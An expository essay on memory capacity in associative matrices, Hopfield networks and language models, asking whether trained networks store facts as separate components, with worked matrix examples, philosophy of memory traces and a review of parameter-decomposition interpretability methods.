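| Holographic trace | 0.4 to 0.5 | trace entry | Information left after errors, at a load where many answers are wrong; the vectors are free |
| Transformer, biographies | about 2 | weight | Partial knowledge counts; word vectors are included in the weights |
| Transformer, random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 | weight | The same |

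The first two rows come from formulas for very large matrices. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction for moderate sizes, and with it the best matrix with $d = 1000$ would hold about 1.07 bits per entry.

The fivefold gap between a transformer and the best matrix doesn't measure their relative efficiency, because only the transformer's size includes its word vectors. The transformer can also adjust those vectors during training, whereas the matrix has to use the random vectors it is given. If we counted the matrix's vectors too, its 46,500 pairs would come to less than 0.01 bits per number. The holographic trace's size also leaves out its vectors, and the figure from Frady and colleagues includes information from many unreliable answers.

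The best Hopfield network and a language model trained on biographies both store 2 bits per weight, but there is no known reason for the match. Gardner's calculation for the Hopfield network assumes a single layer that reproduces patterns exactly, using weights of unlimited precision.

### Learned vectors and related facts

The theorems assume random vectors, unrelated facts, one answer per question and, usually, a single layer. Large language models meet none of these conditions. Some of the differences raise capacity and others lower it.

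Learned vectors cluster, which makes them harder to tell apart. In an extreme example from Dugan and colleagues, one value vector is twice as long as another and points in the same direction. A memory that returns the shorter vector perfectly will still select the longer one, because the longer one has a higher dot product with the output. To select the shorter vector, the memory has to return one that points the opposite way. Dugan and colleagues devised a measure of how separable a set of value vectors is, and it predicted the size of the layer needed to store a set of facts very well. Rescaling the vectors to spread them out more evenly reduced that size by a factor of up to 32.

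A feed-forward layer inside a transformer also receives imperfect keys, because attention mixes some of the surrounding text in with the subject. Garcia and colleagues tested this by putting trained feed-forward layers into a small transformer. Even when a layer returned the right value for every clean key, the transformer used the facts reliably only if that value scored clearly above the others, which takes more weights.

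Allen-Zhu and Li found that one-layer models stored slightly less, with no consistent difference among deeper ones. This supports extending the proportionality to deep models, but it doesn't show that they store facts the way the one-layer constructions do.

Many real questions, such as "Name a city in France", have several correct answers, and Nichani and colleagues leave these out. Many facts also share an answer, which makes the counting bound easier to meet. Storing the answers to a yes-or-no question takes only 0.08 bits per person if 99% of people have the same answer, compared with 1 bit if both answers are equally common. Yet the construction in Theorem 4 needs more hidden units as more facts share an answer, so it may be far from the best use of the weights for such facts.

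A high measured capacity doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about the facts it stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single biography with fixed wording, the models still stored nearly 2 bits per weight. But their earlier work found that models can memorize such texts word by word and then answer almost no questions about them, even after further training on questions about other people. Varying the wording of the biographies fixes this without reducing the number of bits stored.

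*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trained models with 35 million weights on facts about 15,000 invented people, presenting the same facts both as biographies and as question-answer pairs. The models answered nearly all the questions but did less well on the biographies, which the paper attributes to the two formats competing for limited capacity. But if these people have about as many attributes as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's study, their facts take up only about 1% of the capacity available at 2 bits per weight. I would therefore consider the wording or the training as the cause before the number of weights.

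When a model is trained on ordinary text, much of what it can produce isn't specific to any training example. Morris and colleagues found that models memorized individual texts until the data exceeded the models' capacity, then memorized less as they picked up general patterns. When the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, the models completed training texts no more often than texts they had never seen.

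Facts that follow from other facts can take up almost no extra capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies also mention the city where each person works, which is always the city of the employer's headquarters. A model that has stored the employers of a million people needs only 263 more links, each between an employer and a city, to answer correctly which city each of them works in.

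## What it could mean for an item to be individually encoded

A model that works out people's cities from their employers gives the same answers as one that stores every city separately, so its answers alone don't reveal what it stores. People could also mean quite different things by calling an item individually encoded, and each of these tests captures one of them:

- Retrieval: the right cue returns the item in preference to the others.
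- Stability: the item has its own stable state, to which the network returns from similar states.
- Removal: an identifiable component of the weights corresponds to the item, and we could take it out while the rest stayed.
- Activity: that component can be active in one episode and idle in another.
- History: we can trace the component to the event that produced it.

An item that passes the retrieval test is separately retrievable, and one that passes the removal test is separately stored.

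An item can pass one test and fail another. A Hebbian matrix retrieves items but has no stable states. A Hopfield network with ten patterns in 1,000 units has hundreds of stable mixtures that were never stored and have no components of their own. If the same network stores 200 patterns, it retrieves none of them, but we can still subtract any pattern's outer product from the weights.

The table applies the tests to memories that hold no more items than they can retrieve. It assumes we know the item we are asking about, including its key.

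| Memory | Retrieval | Stability | Removal | Activity | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot memory that returns the best match | Yes | No feedback, so no stable states | Yes, delete its row | Yes, the search returns one row | Only with a label or a log |
| Hebbian matrix | Yes, from a list | No feedback | Yes, subtract its outer product | By degrees, as keys overlap | Only with a log |
| Pseudo-inverse matrix | Yes, exactly | No feedback | Partly, its component depends on the other keys | Yes, if the cue is a stored key | Only with a log |
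| Hopfield network, Hebbian | Yes | Yes, with a few wrong units | Yes, subtract its outer product | By degrees, as the state overlaps with the pattern | Only with a log |
| Holographic trace | Yes, with a clean-up memory | No feedback | Yes, subtract its convolution | By degrees, every pair adds noise to every lookup | Only with a log |
| Modern Hopfield network, one row per pattern | Yes | Yes, if the others are far enough away | Yes, delete its row | Nearly, the other rows get tiny weights | Only with a label or a log |
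| Trained language model | Yes, for many facts | Not defined for a fact in the weights | Unknown for most facts | Unknown for most facts | Not from the weights alone |

The language model's row has two unknowns because its weights come without a list of keys and values, so it is unclear which components to test.

### Taking one item out

As with the small grid, subtracting a pair's outer product from a Hebbian matrix leaves exactly the matrix that would have existed without the pair. The answers for other keys can change, though, because the subtraction also removes the pair's crosstalk.

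The pseudo-inverse rule has the opposite effect. In the worked example, subtracting the outer product of $v_1$ and the first pair's corrected key, (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5), leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -1 & 0.25 & 0.5 \\ -0.25 & 1 & -0.25 & -0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0 & 0.25 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix returns zeros for $k_1$ and still returns $v_2$ and $v_3$ exactly. But it is not the matrix that the rule would have produced from the second and third pairs alone, which is

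$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 0 & 1/3 & -1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A memory that had never held the first pair would return (−1, 1, ⅓) for $k_1$ instead of zeros. Removing a Hebbian item thus leaves the other components unchanged, while removing a pseudo-inverse item leaves the other answers unchanged. Erasing all evidence of an item requires the Hebbian kind of removal. The pseudo-inverse kind is better for deleting one answer without disturbing the others, but it requires knowing every key to work out what to subtract.

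### One memory, two inventories

Both kinds of removal require someone who knows what went into the matrix. Suppose instead that we find this one and have no record of how it came about:

$$I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Hebbian storage produces it from the two axis vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), if each serves as its own value:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = I$$

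If we turn both vectors by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and storing these gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = I$$

The two histories have no item in common but produce identical matrices, so no test of the matrix can show which pair was stored.

Retrieval can't show which pair of vectors was stored, because the identity matrix returns every vector unchanged. If the list of candidates contains all four vectors, each is the best match when we use it as the cue, so we can retrieve four separate items from a memory that stored two. Removal also works equally well for all four. If someone stored the axis vectors and we subtract the outer product of (0.71, 0.71) with itself, we are left with an intact memory of (−0.71, 0.71), which was never stored.

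Any other angle would work too. Even the number of items is uncertain unless we know how long the vectors were, since three vectors of length 0.82, pointing 120 degrees apart, also have outer products with themselves that add up to the identity matrix.

The identity matrix is special in returning every input unchanged, but the ambiguity affects every matrix of rank two or more. If we put the values side by side as the columns of $V$ and the keys as the columns of $K$, the Hebbian sum is $VK^T$. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

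$$VK^{T} = (VR)(R^{-1}K^{T})$$

The values on the right-hand side are mixtures of the old values, and the keys are different mixtures of the old keys. At rank one, $R$ is a single number, so it can only lengthen the value and shorten the key, or the reverse. At rank two and above, $R$ produces new items.

The pseudo-inverse rule restricts the possible inventories even less. If we choose any 1,000 keys for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, with no key a weighted sum of the others, and record the matrix's output for each, the rule rebuilds the same matrix from those keys and outputs, so every such set of keys is a possible inventory.

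Even a mathematically unique decomposition may not recover the stored items. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into outer products whose keys are orthogonal to one another and whose values are too. It is unique unless two of the components are equally strong. For the two-pair grid of the worked example, it gives keys that point along (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which aren't the ones we stored. The decomposition misses them because $v_1$ and $v_2$ are not orthogonal, and stored items don't have to be.

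Knowing the format of the items can help much more. If we know that the same grid contains two pairs whose entries are all +1 or −1, only the original pairs fit, except that the signs of a key and its value can be reversed together. We supply this rule from outside the matrix, and with a different rule the same grid contains different individual items.

Even strictly defined terms can fail to describe what a network has stored. In Krotov and Hopfield's example, the contributions of four three-unit patterns cancel in every Hebbian weight, so a network that has stored all four has exactly the same weights as an empty one.

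### What the rest of the network can settle

When a matrix is part of a larger network, other layers supply its inputs and use its outputs, which may give a reason to prefer one list of its stored items over another.

Suppose the identity matrix feeds into units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, as units in many networks do. Both axis vectors get through unchanged. The turned vector (−0.71, 0.71) comes out as (0, 0.71), which matches the axis vector (0, 1) better than the original. The nonlinear units make the two inventories behave differently, even though the matrix is the same.

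Which inventory is simpler can also depend on the inputs. If the network supplies only axis vectors, each output takes one component to describe in the axis inventory but two in the turned inventory, because each axis vector overlaps with both turned vectors. The reverse holds if the network supplies only turned vectors. With equal numbers of each, both inventories average one and a half components per input.

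In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a method for trained networks. A network's weights have no obvious division into parts, so they split each weight matrix into a sum of outer products, possibly more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, and train these parts to meet several requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary for any one input. Removing any combination of unnecessary parts must also preserve the network's behaviour. They compare the method to a singular value decomposition that also takes into account what later layers do with the output.

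They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Many of the parts were easy to interpret, and the researchers could use them to edit how the model predicts emotions. But the behaviours they describe in most detail, such as closing brackets and choosing between gendered possessive pronouns, are general patterns of language. This is evidence that the rest of a network can narrow down the inventory, but not that each fact a model can state has its own part. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

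Removing a part is also an imperfect test of what it does. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites findings that later components can compensate for a missing one, so removing a component may understate its role. Altering activity instead of weights can overstate the role, by changing the output through a route that the undisturbed network doesn't use.

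Even a perfect version of this approach would identify the parts that the network uses now, which may not be the parts that were stored. If someone built the identity matrix from axis vectors and the network then used it only with rotated ones, the method would correctly describe how the memory works but would favour the rotated vectors over the axis vectors that were stored.

### Active in one episode, idle in another

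In *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989), the philosopher Martin Davies gave an influential account of what it takes for a system to have separate internal parts. His subject was tacit knowledge, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammatical rules that she can't state.

Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has an axiom for each name and each predicate, plus a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings, so a speaker's understanding of all hundred sentences doesn't show which theory she tacitly knows.

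Davies answers that the causal structure inside the speaker has to match the structure of the theory. Where the theory uses a single axiom to derive the meanings of ten sentences, the speaker must have a single state that helps to cause her understanding of all ten. That state doesn't have to represent the axiom explicitly. Damage to the state for one name should affect her understanding of the ten sentences that contain the name, but not of the other ninety, in which the state plays no part.

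Davies's requirement of a common cause is more informative when several questions draw on the same stored material than in a simple key-value memory, where each item has only one cue. In one of the constructions by Nichani and colleagues, an attention layer answers "What is the capital of France?" by adding a list of all answers about France to a list of all capitals. The list for France is a common cause of every answer about France and is not used when the question is about Japan.

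The entry for Paris in that list is a harder case. We can remove it, and the model then no longer knows the capital, because Paris scores no higher than Tokyo or the euro. But the entry also contributes when the question is about France's currency:

| Candidate | From "France" | From "currency" | Score | Score without the France–Paris entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| euro | 1 | 1 | **2** | **2** |
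| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| yen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entry affects the scores but not the answer. Whether we call it active depends on whether "active" means contributing to the scores or being necessary for the answer.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a component as active, or causally important, for an input if the model needs it to compute the output. A component is unimportant to the extent that we can remove it, partly or fully and together with other unimportant components, without changing the output. By this standard, the France–Paris entry is active in the question about currency if we count the scores as the output, but not if we count only the model's answer.

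The clause about removing components together matters because components can cancel. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses a similarly strict definition of inactive components to exclude this case. In the network with Krotov and Hopfield's four patterns, removing all four changes nothing, since the weights are zero with or without them. If that were the only test, every pattern would count as inactive. But removing just one makes the weights nonzero, so none of the patterns is inactive under the strict definition.

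This strict requirement is very hard for a heavily loaded Hebbian matrix to meet. With random vectors of dimension $d = 1000$, looking up a stored key gives the right value a lead of about 1 over a given competitor. Each of the other stored pairs raises or lowers that lead by about 0.0009 on average, so hardly any of them makes a difference by itself. But if the matrix holds $n$ pairs, removing all those that raise the lead and keeping those that lower it reduces the lead by about $0.00045n$, which eliminates it at about 2,200 pairs.

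By this estimate, the limit is about $2.2d$, while the Hebbian matrix can retrieve 13,200 pairs and its capacity grows almost as fast as $d^2$. Between these two limits, each lookup still returns the right value, but only because the crosstalk from thousands of other pairs roughly cancels. If activity means being needed in some combination, those pairs count as active. Orthogonal keys avoid crosstalk, but there can be only $d$ of them.

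Davies concluded that descriptions of tacit knowledge are only approximately true of connectionist networks like those Hinton and colleagues describe. The approximation is excellent for a lightly loaded matrix. At higher loads, one can treat each pair as a separate cause when considering it alone, but not when considering the combined effect of all the others.

### Tracing a component to an event

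A component could pass every test so far even if we couldn't tell where it came from. Philosophers of memory have argued about this because many think remembering an event requires the right kind of connection to it.

The standard view is the causal theory of memory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed in 1966. In their best-known example, a man called Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident makes Kent forget the first, and Gray tells him what happened. Later, Kent forgets that he heard it from Gray and believes he is remembering the accident. What he imagines is accurate, and the accident caused it through Gray's retelling. Martin and Deutscher say that Kent has relearned the event instead of remembering it, because no memory trace inside him connects the experience with what he now imagines.

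Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, identify two commitments in this view. Each trace must be a distinct state, so that we can distinguish its causal chain from those of other memories, and it must have distinct content. A photograph in an album would satisfy both.

Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, argues that distributed traces conflict with the causal theory of memory. Some of the theory's defenders had adopted distributed traces to keep up with cognitive science, without noticing the conflict. If similar memories blend in overlapping patterns, the strength of any connection reflects many experiences, and individual traces leave no "lasting, distinctive mark on the network" (Robins, quoted in Langland-Hassan, *Propping up the Causal Theory*). The causal theory would then have no way to distinguish remembering from relearning. Her conclusion is conditional,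 since she doesn't claim that human memory is distributed in this way.

The Hebbian matrix supports only part of this argument. An event leaves a lasting mark, because its outer product stays in the sum and the weights would differ by exactly that amount without the event. But the mark isn't distinctive, because another history could have produced the same weights, as with the identity matrix. We can reproduce Kent's case by storing a pair, subtracting it and storing it again from another source, which gives the same matrix as if the pair had never been removed.

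An undated file in a cabinet has a similar weakness, since someone could shred it and replace it with an identical copy. But the file is a sheet of paper whose movements we could have followed. The matrix contains nothing that belongs to one event, so we could tell only from a log of what was added. With bounded weights, or any rule that depends on what the memory already holds, we would also need to know the order of the events, and would probably have to repeat the storage without the event in question to find out what difference it made.

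One response is to give up the causal requirement, as Kourken Michaelian has. He holds that remembering is a reliable way of imagining one's past. Sutton and O'Brien, in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, argue that distributed traces can have content and are compatible with a causal theory. Such a theory could, for instance, require some causal connection with the event without requiring that this connection be separate from all others. That would fit a Hebbian matrix well, but it makes relearning harder to exclude.

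Langland-Hassan still requires a separate causal chain but no longer expects the trace to provide it. He calls a trace monogamous if it comes from a single event and helps us remember only that event, and promiscuous if several events shape it and it can help us remember each of them. A promiscuous trace is like a stage prop used in many scenes, because we can't tell from the prop alone which scene is playing.

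He supports this with his own experience. He has cooked saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He has made oatmeal about once a week for three months and can no longer remember the first time, though he can picture it accurately. He argues that if the brain kept a separate recording of each occasion, the later ones shouldn't erase the first, and that keeping a dozen recordings he can't tell apart would make little sense.

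He explains that when he made oatmeal again, he lost the belief that he had made it exactly once. Cooking saag paneer caused him to believe that he had cooked it exactly once. If he retains this belief and later combines it with suitable props, he remembers the event, even if all the props are older than the event. The belief provides the causal chain from the event to the memory. Relearning lacks this chain because the person gets the belief from someone else's testimony.

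For events that happen often, Langland-Hassan suggests a different link. Jonah locks his door, walks to the lift and wonders whether he locked it. He has seen and pictured himself locking it countless times, but the picture now comes to mind with unusual ease because he has just done it. That short-lived ease depends on this particular occasion. Langland-Hassan presents both mechanisms as plausible ways memory could work, not as established findings.

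Hopfield networks suggest another explanation for the oatmeal example. In Kang and Toyoizumi's calculations, similar examples eventually merge into what they have in common. The first example's outer product remains unchanged in the weights, and the later examples aren't redundant, because together they improve the representation of what the examples share. In such a network, repetition can cause forgetting without anyone losing a belief. This shows only that superposed storage can have this effect, not that human memory works this way.

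In *A Place for the Memory Trace*, Robins (2025) discusses experiments in which neuroscientists appear to manipulate single memories. Working mostly with mice, they make the cells that are active during an experience sensitive to light, and can later reactivate the memory by switching on a light. She suggests that traces may be worth including in a theory because they explain how animals and people retain particular experiences, which accounts that emphasize general patterns tend to neglect.

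These experiments come close to passing the history test, but they rely on researchers marking the cells during the experience, much as someone might write down each key and value before adding them to a matrix. Without the mark, the researchers would have to find the right cells among all the others. The mark also doesn't show that the cells serve only that memory.

Langland-Hassan's solution also needs something to persist. His belief that he has cooked saag paneer only once has to last from that evening until he remembers the event. He thinks two events will rarely produce the same belief of this kind, because its content concerns a single event. Otherwise, he assumes that there is a fact about whether a person has kept a particular belief. That assumption needs its own defence if beliefs also share their connections with everything else a person has learned, since William Ramsey, Stephen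 Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that some networks contain no such separate beliefs.

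## Does capacity show that facts are separately encoded?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that a network that keeps all its knowledge in shared weights contains no individual beliefs. Two other arguments lead to the opposite conclusion, that a language model must store its facts individually. One is based on the number of facts a model can return, and the other on the match between attention and modern Hopfield networks. None of the three arguments is valid as it stands.

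### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues begin with the everyday view of belief. On this view, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel where the butler says he slept is closed for the season, and that the train the butler says he took no longer runs. Each belief gives him a reason to think the butler is lying. If he draws that conclusion, we assume there is a fact about whether he drew it from the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

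They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, plus four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it by gradient descent until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Network B had the same design and training but also learned a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs".

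The argument runs as follows:

1. On the everyday view, a belief is a separate state that can play a part in one episode of thinking and stay idle in another.
2. In Network A, each weight helps to encode many propositions, and each answer depends on many weights.
3. So no part of Network A represents one particular proposition.
4. So it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether one stored proposition played a causal role in an answer.
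5. If human memory works like Network A, people have no beliefs in the everyday sense.

The conclusion depends on human memory working this way, which Ramsey and colleagues don't claim. They expected opponents of such networks to welcome the argument as a reason to reject the networks.

Network B is meant to support step 3. In a conventional model of memory, each proposition has its own labelled node, which we can add or delete without changing the others. But the differences between Networks A and B are "many and widespread", and no identifiable part of Network B represents "Fish have eggs". This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks that start from different random weights will usually differ everywhere even if they learn the same propositions.

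Limited capacity didn't force the propositions to share weights either, because sixteen true-or-false answers take up only 16 bits and Network A has 73 adjustable parameters.

### The seventeenth proposition as an outer product

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, as we can see by putting the same propositions into a Hebbian matrix. Take the codes that Ramsey and colleagues used and replace each 0 by −1, so that every subject $s$ and every predicate $p$ becomes a vector of eight +1s and −1s. Let $y$ be +1 for a true proposition and −1 for a false one, and store

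$$M = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i y_i\,p_i s_i^{T}$$

The matrix has 64 entries, the same as the number of weights between Network A's input and hidden units. We test whether a predicate applies to a subject by computing the score $p^T M s$. With these codes the vectors for dogs, cats and fish happen to be orthogonal, so propositions about one animal don't interfere with questions about another. The ten true propositions score between 4 and 20, and the six false ones between −12 and 0. If we count any score above 1 as a yes, the matrix gets all 16 right.

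To store "Fish have eggs", we add one more outer product to the matrix, and all 17 answers are then right with the same cut-off. This addition changes all 64 entries, so the difference is as widespread as any between Networks A and B. But it is a single component, and subtracting it restores the earlier matrix exactly.

The causal question also has a definite answer here. Ramsey and colleagues report that Network A classified "Cats have legs" as true, although it was not among the training propositions. The matrix also classifies it as true, with a score of 4, and we can list where that score comes from.

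| Stored proposition | Stored as | Contribution to "Cats have legs" |
|---|---|---|
| Cats have fur | true | 0 |
| Cats have paws | true | 0 |
| Cats have fleas | true | 4 |
| Cats have gills | false | 4 |
| Cats have fins | false | −4 |
| All those about dogs and fish | | 0 |

If we remove the item about fleas or the one about gills, the score falls to 0 and the answer becomes no. The items about fur and paws played no part. This is just the sort of thing we wanted to know about Clouseau, even if "cats have fleas and no gills" is a poor reason to believe that they have legs. (By similar reasoning, the matrix concludes that dogs have gills.)

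Ramsey and colleagues can reply that trained networks are not Hebbian. They restrict their argument to networks in which nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition, which excludes a Hebbian matrix whose contents are known. But they then need independent evidence that trained networks meet this condition, and the sharing of weights doesn't provide it.

Network A probably differs from the matrix. Without its hidden units, it could only add a score for the subject to a score for the predicate. "Fish have scales" is true and "Dogs have scales" is false, so fish would need a higher score than dogs, but the propositions about legs require the opposite. The network therefore depends on its nonlinear hidden units, and how much a training step on one proposition changes the weights depends on how training on the others has already changed them.

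If we logged every weight change during plain gradient descent, we could still add up the changes due to "Fish have eggs". The final weights would equal the starting weights plus 17 such totals, one for each proposition. But subtracting one total would generally not give the network we would have gotten by training without that proposition, and it might spoil other answers. So each item can contribute to a trained network without having its own removable component.

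Ramsey and colleagues also point out that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that we can describe in terms of weights and units. It doesn't help their critics much to say that every matrix storing the proposition contains its outer product, because any matrix is the sum of that outer product and some remainder. Without a record of what was stored, or some way to choose between decompositions, the shared component is just a result of how we chose to write the matrix.

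### Who has to prove what

A trained network might contain a discrete code that nobody has noticed. Ramsey and colleagues discuss an analogy with a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. The sentence would be hard to find in the raw memory, but someone who understood the system could erase it and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such a code in their networks, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. But they think critics have to show that such a code is likely, not just possible.

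That is fair to a critic who claims that the code exists. The claim in step 3, however, is that it does not exist, and the evidence given is that nobody can find one by looking at the weights. Nobody could find the seventeenth outer product by looking at the 64 entries either. Until there is a better test, it is reasonable to leave the question open for trained networks.

Other critics proposed places where individual beliefs might be found in a network. Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins pointed to the pattern of activity across the hidden units when the network is given a proposition as input. Ramsey and colleagues answer that this pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. Ned Block and Frank Jackson pointed instead to the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The reply is that all these dispositions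 depend on the same weights, so one can't be causally active while another is idle.

The Hebbian matrix gives a further reason to distinguish dispositions from stored items. Before we added "Fish have eggs", the matrix already gave that proposition a score of 6, so it was disposed to answer yes even though we had stored nothing about eggs in it.

Daniel Dennett raised a more practical doubt, that such networks might never learn more than a few propositions. Language models now learn far more than that. Another objection was that people can learn where the car keys are by being told once, while Network A would need retraining.

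Andy Clark rejected the first premise in his book *Associative Engines*, which Stich (1994) reviewed in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*. Following Dennett, Clark holds that having beliefs means behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs, whatever is going on inside. By that standard alone, a robot that runs on a gigantic look-up table would have beliefs, so he adds that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept.

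Stich objects that his cat probably can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, yet his family would insist that it has beliefs. He adds that what ordinary people assume about beliefs is an empirical question, which philosophers, himself included, have tried to answer without gathering data. If Clark's view is correct, the argument doesn't undermine beliefs. But Clark's view makes the inner workings largely irrelevant to belief, so it is no evidence about whether the weights have a component for each item.

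### From many facts to many parts

The argument from capacity has three steps. A model returns $n$ independent facts, each with $M$ possible answers. By the counting bound, its memory must have at least $M^n$ distinguishable states. So it must encode $n$ separate things.

The last step fails because a memory can have enough states without having a part for each fact. Error-correcting codes are built this way. Suppose we want to store three facts, each a number from 0 to 10, and their values are 1, 4 and 2. A code that Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published in 1960 uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial:

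$$c(x) = 1 + 4x + 2x^2 \pmod{11}$$

The last bracket means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. For $x = 1$ to 5, this gives the five symbols 7, 6, 9, 5, 5, which we store instead of the facts.

Every symbol depends on all three facts. Any three symbols determine the polynomial and therefore all the facts, while any two leave each fact completely undetermined. If someone deleted symbols one at a time to find where the second fact is stored, the first two deletions would lose no facts and the third would lose all three.

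As in a Hebbian matrix, each fact in this code still makes a contribution that we can subtract. The first fact adds 1 to every symbol, and subtracting that 1 leaves the other two facts in place. We can eliminate these separate contributions by listing all 1,331 possible combinations of three facts in random order and storing only the position of the right one. Anyone with the list can still use the position to look up each fact. But if one fact changes, the position changes to an unrelated number, so no fact contributes a fixed amount to what is stored.

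| Memory | What it contains | What belongs to each fact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 1, 4, 2 | Its own slot |
| Error-correcting code | 7, 6, 9, 5, 5 | A contribution to every symbol |
| Position in a shuffled list | One number from 1 to 1,331 | Neither a slot nor a fixed contribution |

All three memories return all three facts. The plain list and the shuffled position also use the same minimum number of states, so we can't tell which kind a memory is even if we know it exactly meets the counting bound.

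Encryption can scramble a large table and recover it using a short secret key and a fixed procedure, without any shuffled list. This answers a defender who might object that recovery depends entirely on the list, which would be impossibly long for a million facts.

A better reply is that a language model has to produce its answers in a limited number of steps, using weights that gradient descent could find. This probably rules out anything as convoluted as encryption. But that argument depends on the limits on reading and learning, not on capacity. Those limits also don't imply that each fact has its own part of the weights, since a Hebbian matrix can be read with one multiplication even though it stores every item in every entry.

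What capacity does establish is that the memory's state depends on every fact.

High capacity can even be evidence against some kinds of individual storage. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the 2,000 weights of one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer with $d = 1000$ could hold about 270 facts of 15 bits each, so a layer that full can't have a separate unit for each fact.

### From attention to facts in the weights

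Another argument for individual storage relies on the formula for attention, which is the update rule of a modern Hopfield network. The usual form of that network is a slot memory. According to this argument, a transformer therefore stores its items in separate rows, and since it can answer questions about capitals and birth dates, it must store those facts in separate rows too.

The problem with this argument is that "items" refers to two different things. The rows in the premises are keys and values that the model computes from the current text, whereas the facts in the conclusion come from training. Suppose a user writes that her cat is called Biscuit and later asks for the cat's name. The model can answer after being told once because it finds the name through rows it computed from her message. If we clear those rows, it can no longer retrieve the name. But if she asks for the capital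 of France in a new conversation, the model answers "Paris", even though no rows existed before she typed the question.

Feed-forward layers don't repair the argument, although their input and output weights also look like rows of keys and values. Mor Geva and colleagues described these layers as key-value memories in 2021. Their rows are at least part of the trained weights, which are what the argument needs to be about. But the formula doesn't specify what training puts into a row, and a layer filled to capacity holds hundreds of facts per row. The trained matrices inside the attention layer don't help either, because the one that produces the values is part of a linear associative memory, the kind that superposes its items.

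### Searching the weights for components

If trained weights contained a hidden discrete code, it would have to be detectable without a list of what the weights store. Parameter decomposition is the most direct attempt to find such a code. It tries to express a network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which are necessary for any one input.

The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each of its components is as large as the whole network. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps a fixed number of them and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It worked on three toy models, but according to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, it needs a lot of memory, works only for a narrow range of settings and relies on estimates that are often poor.

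The stochastic version instead splits each weight matrix into outer products $u_c v_c^T$. A small trained function predicts the importance $g_c$ of each one for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the component by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with $g_c = 1$ always stays whole, while one with $g_c = 0$ may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training lowers the importances as far as it can while the network's output stays the same. In toy models with known mechanisms, this method recovered the right components, including in a model with an added identity matrix that had defeated its predecessor. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends it further, and describes a parallel approach that reconstructs the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

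Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversary, which searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage. They explain why with an example. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every training example, chosen to produce the right output for that example alone, and adds one leftover component to make the total match the weights. This is only a look-up table that its inventor could have written without examining the network, even though it looks like a perfect set of individually stored items. It fails when components from other examples stay switched on, because those components interfere.

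Their method divided a model with 67 million weights into components, of which 9,972 were in use and about 205 mattered at any one position in a text. When they made between half and four times as many components available, the number in use hardly changed. This suggests that the components reflect something about the network, since a method that produced arbitrary components would have produced more when more were available.

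Some components resemble the word processor's scattered sentence. Two of them together direct attention to recent words. Their weights are spread over several attention heads, and removing their joint contribution removes this attention from every head that had it. However, these components matter for at least 96% of words, unlike a belief that is usually idle. Others are more selective. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that is active at the start of emoticons and rewrote it so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They say they picked this example because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same effect with less disturbance elsewhere.

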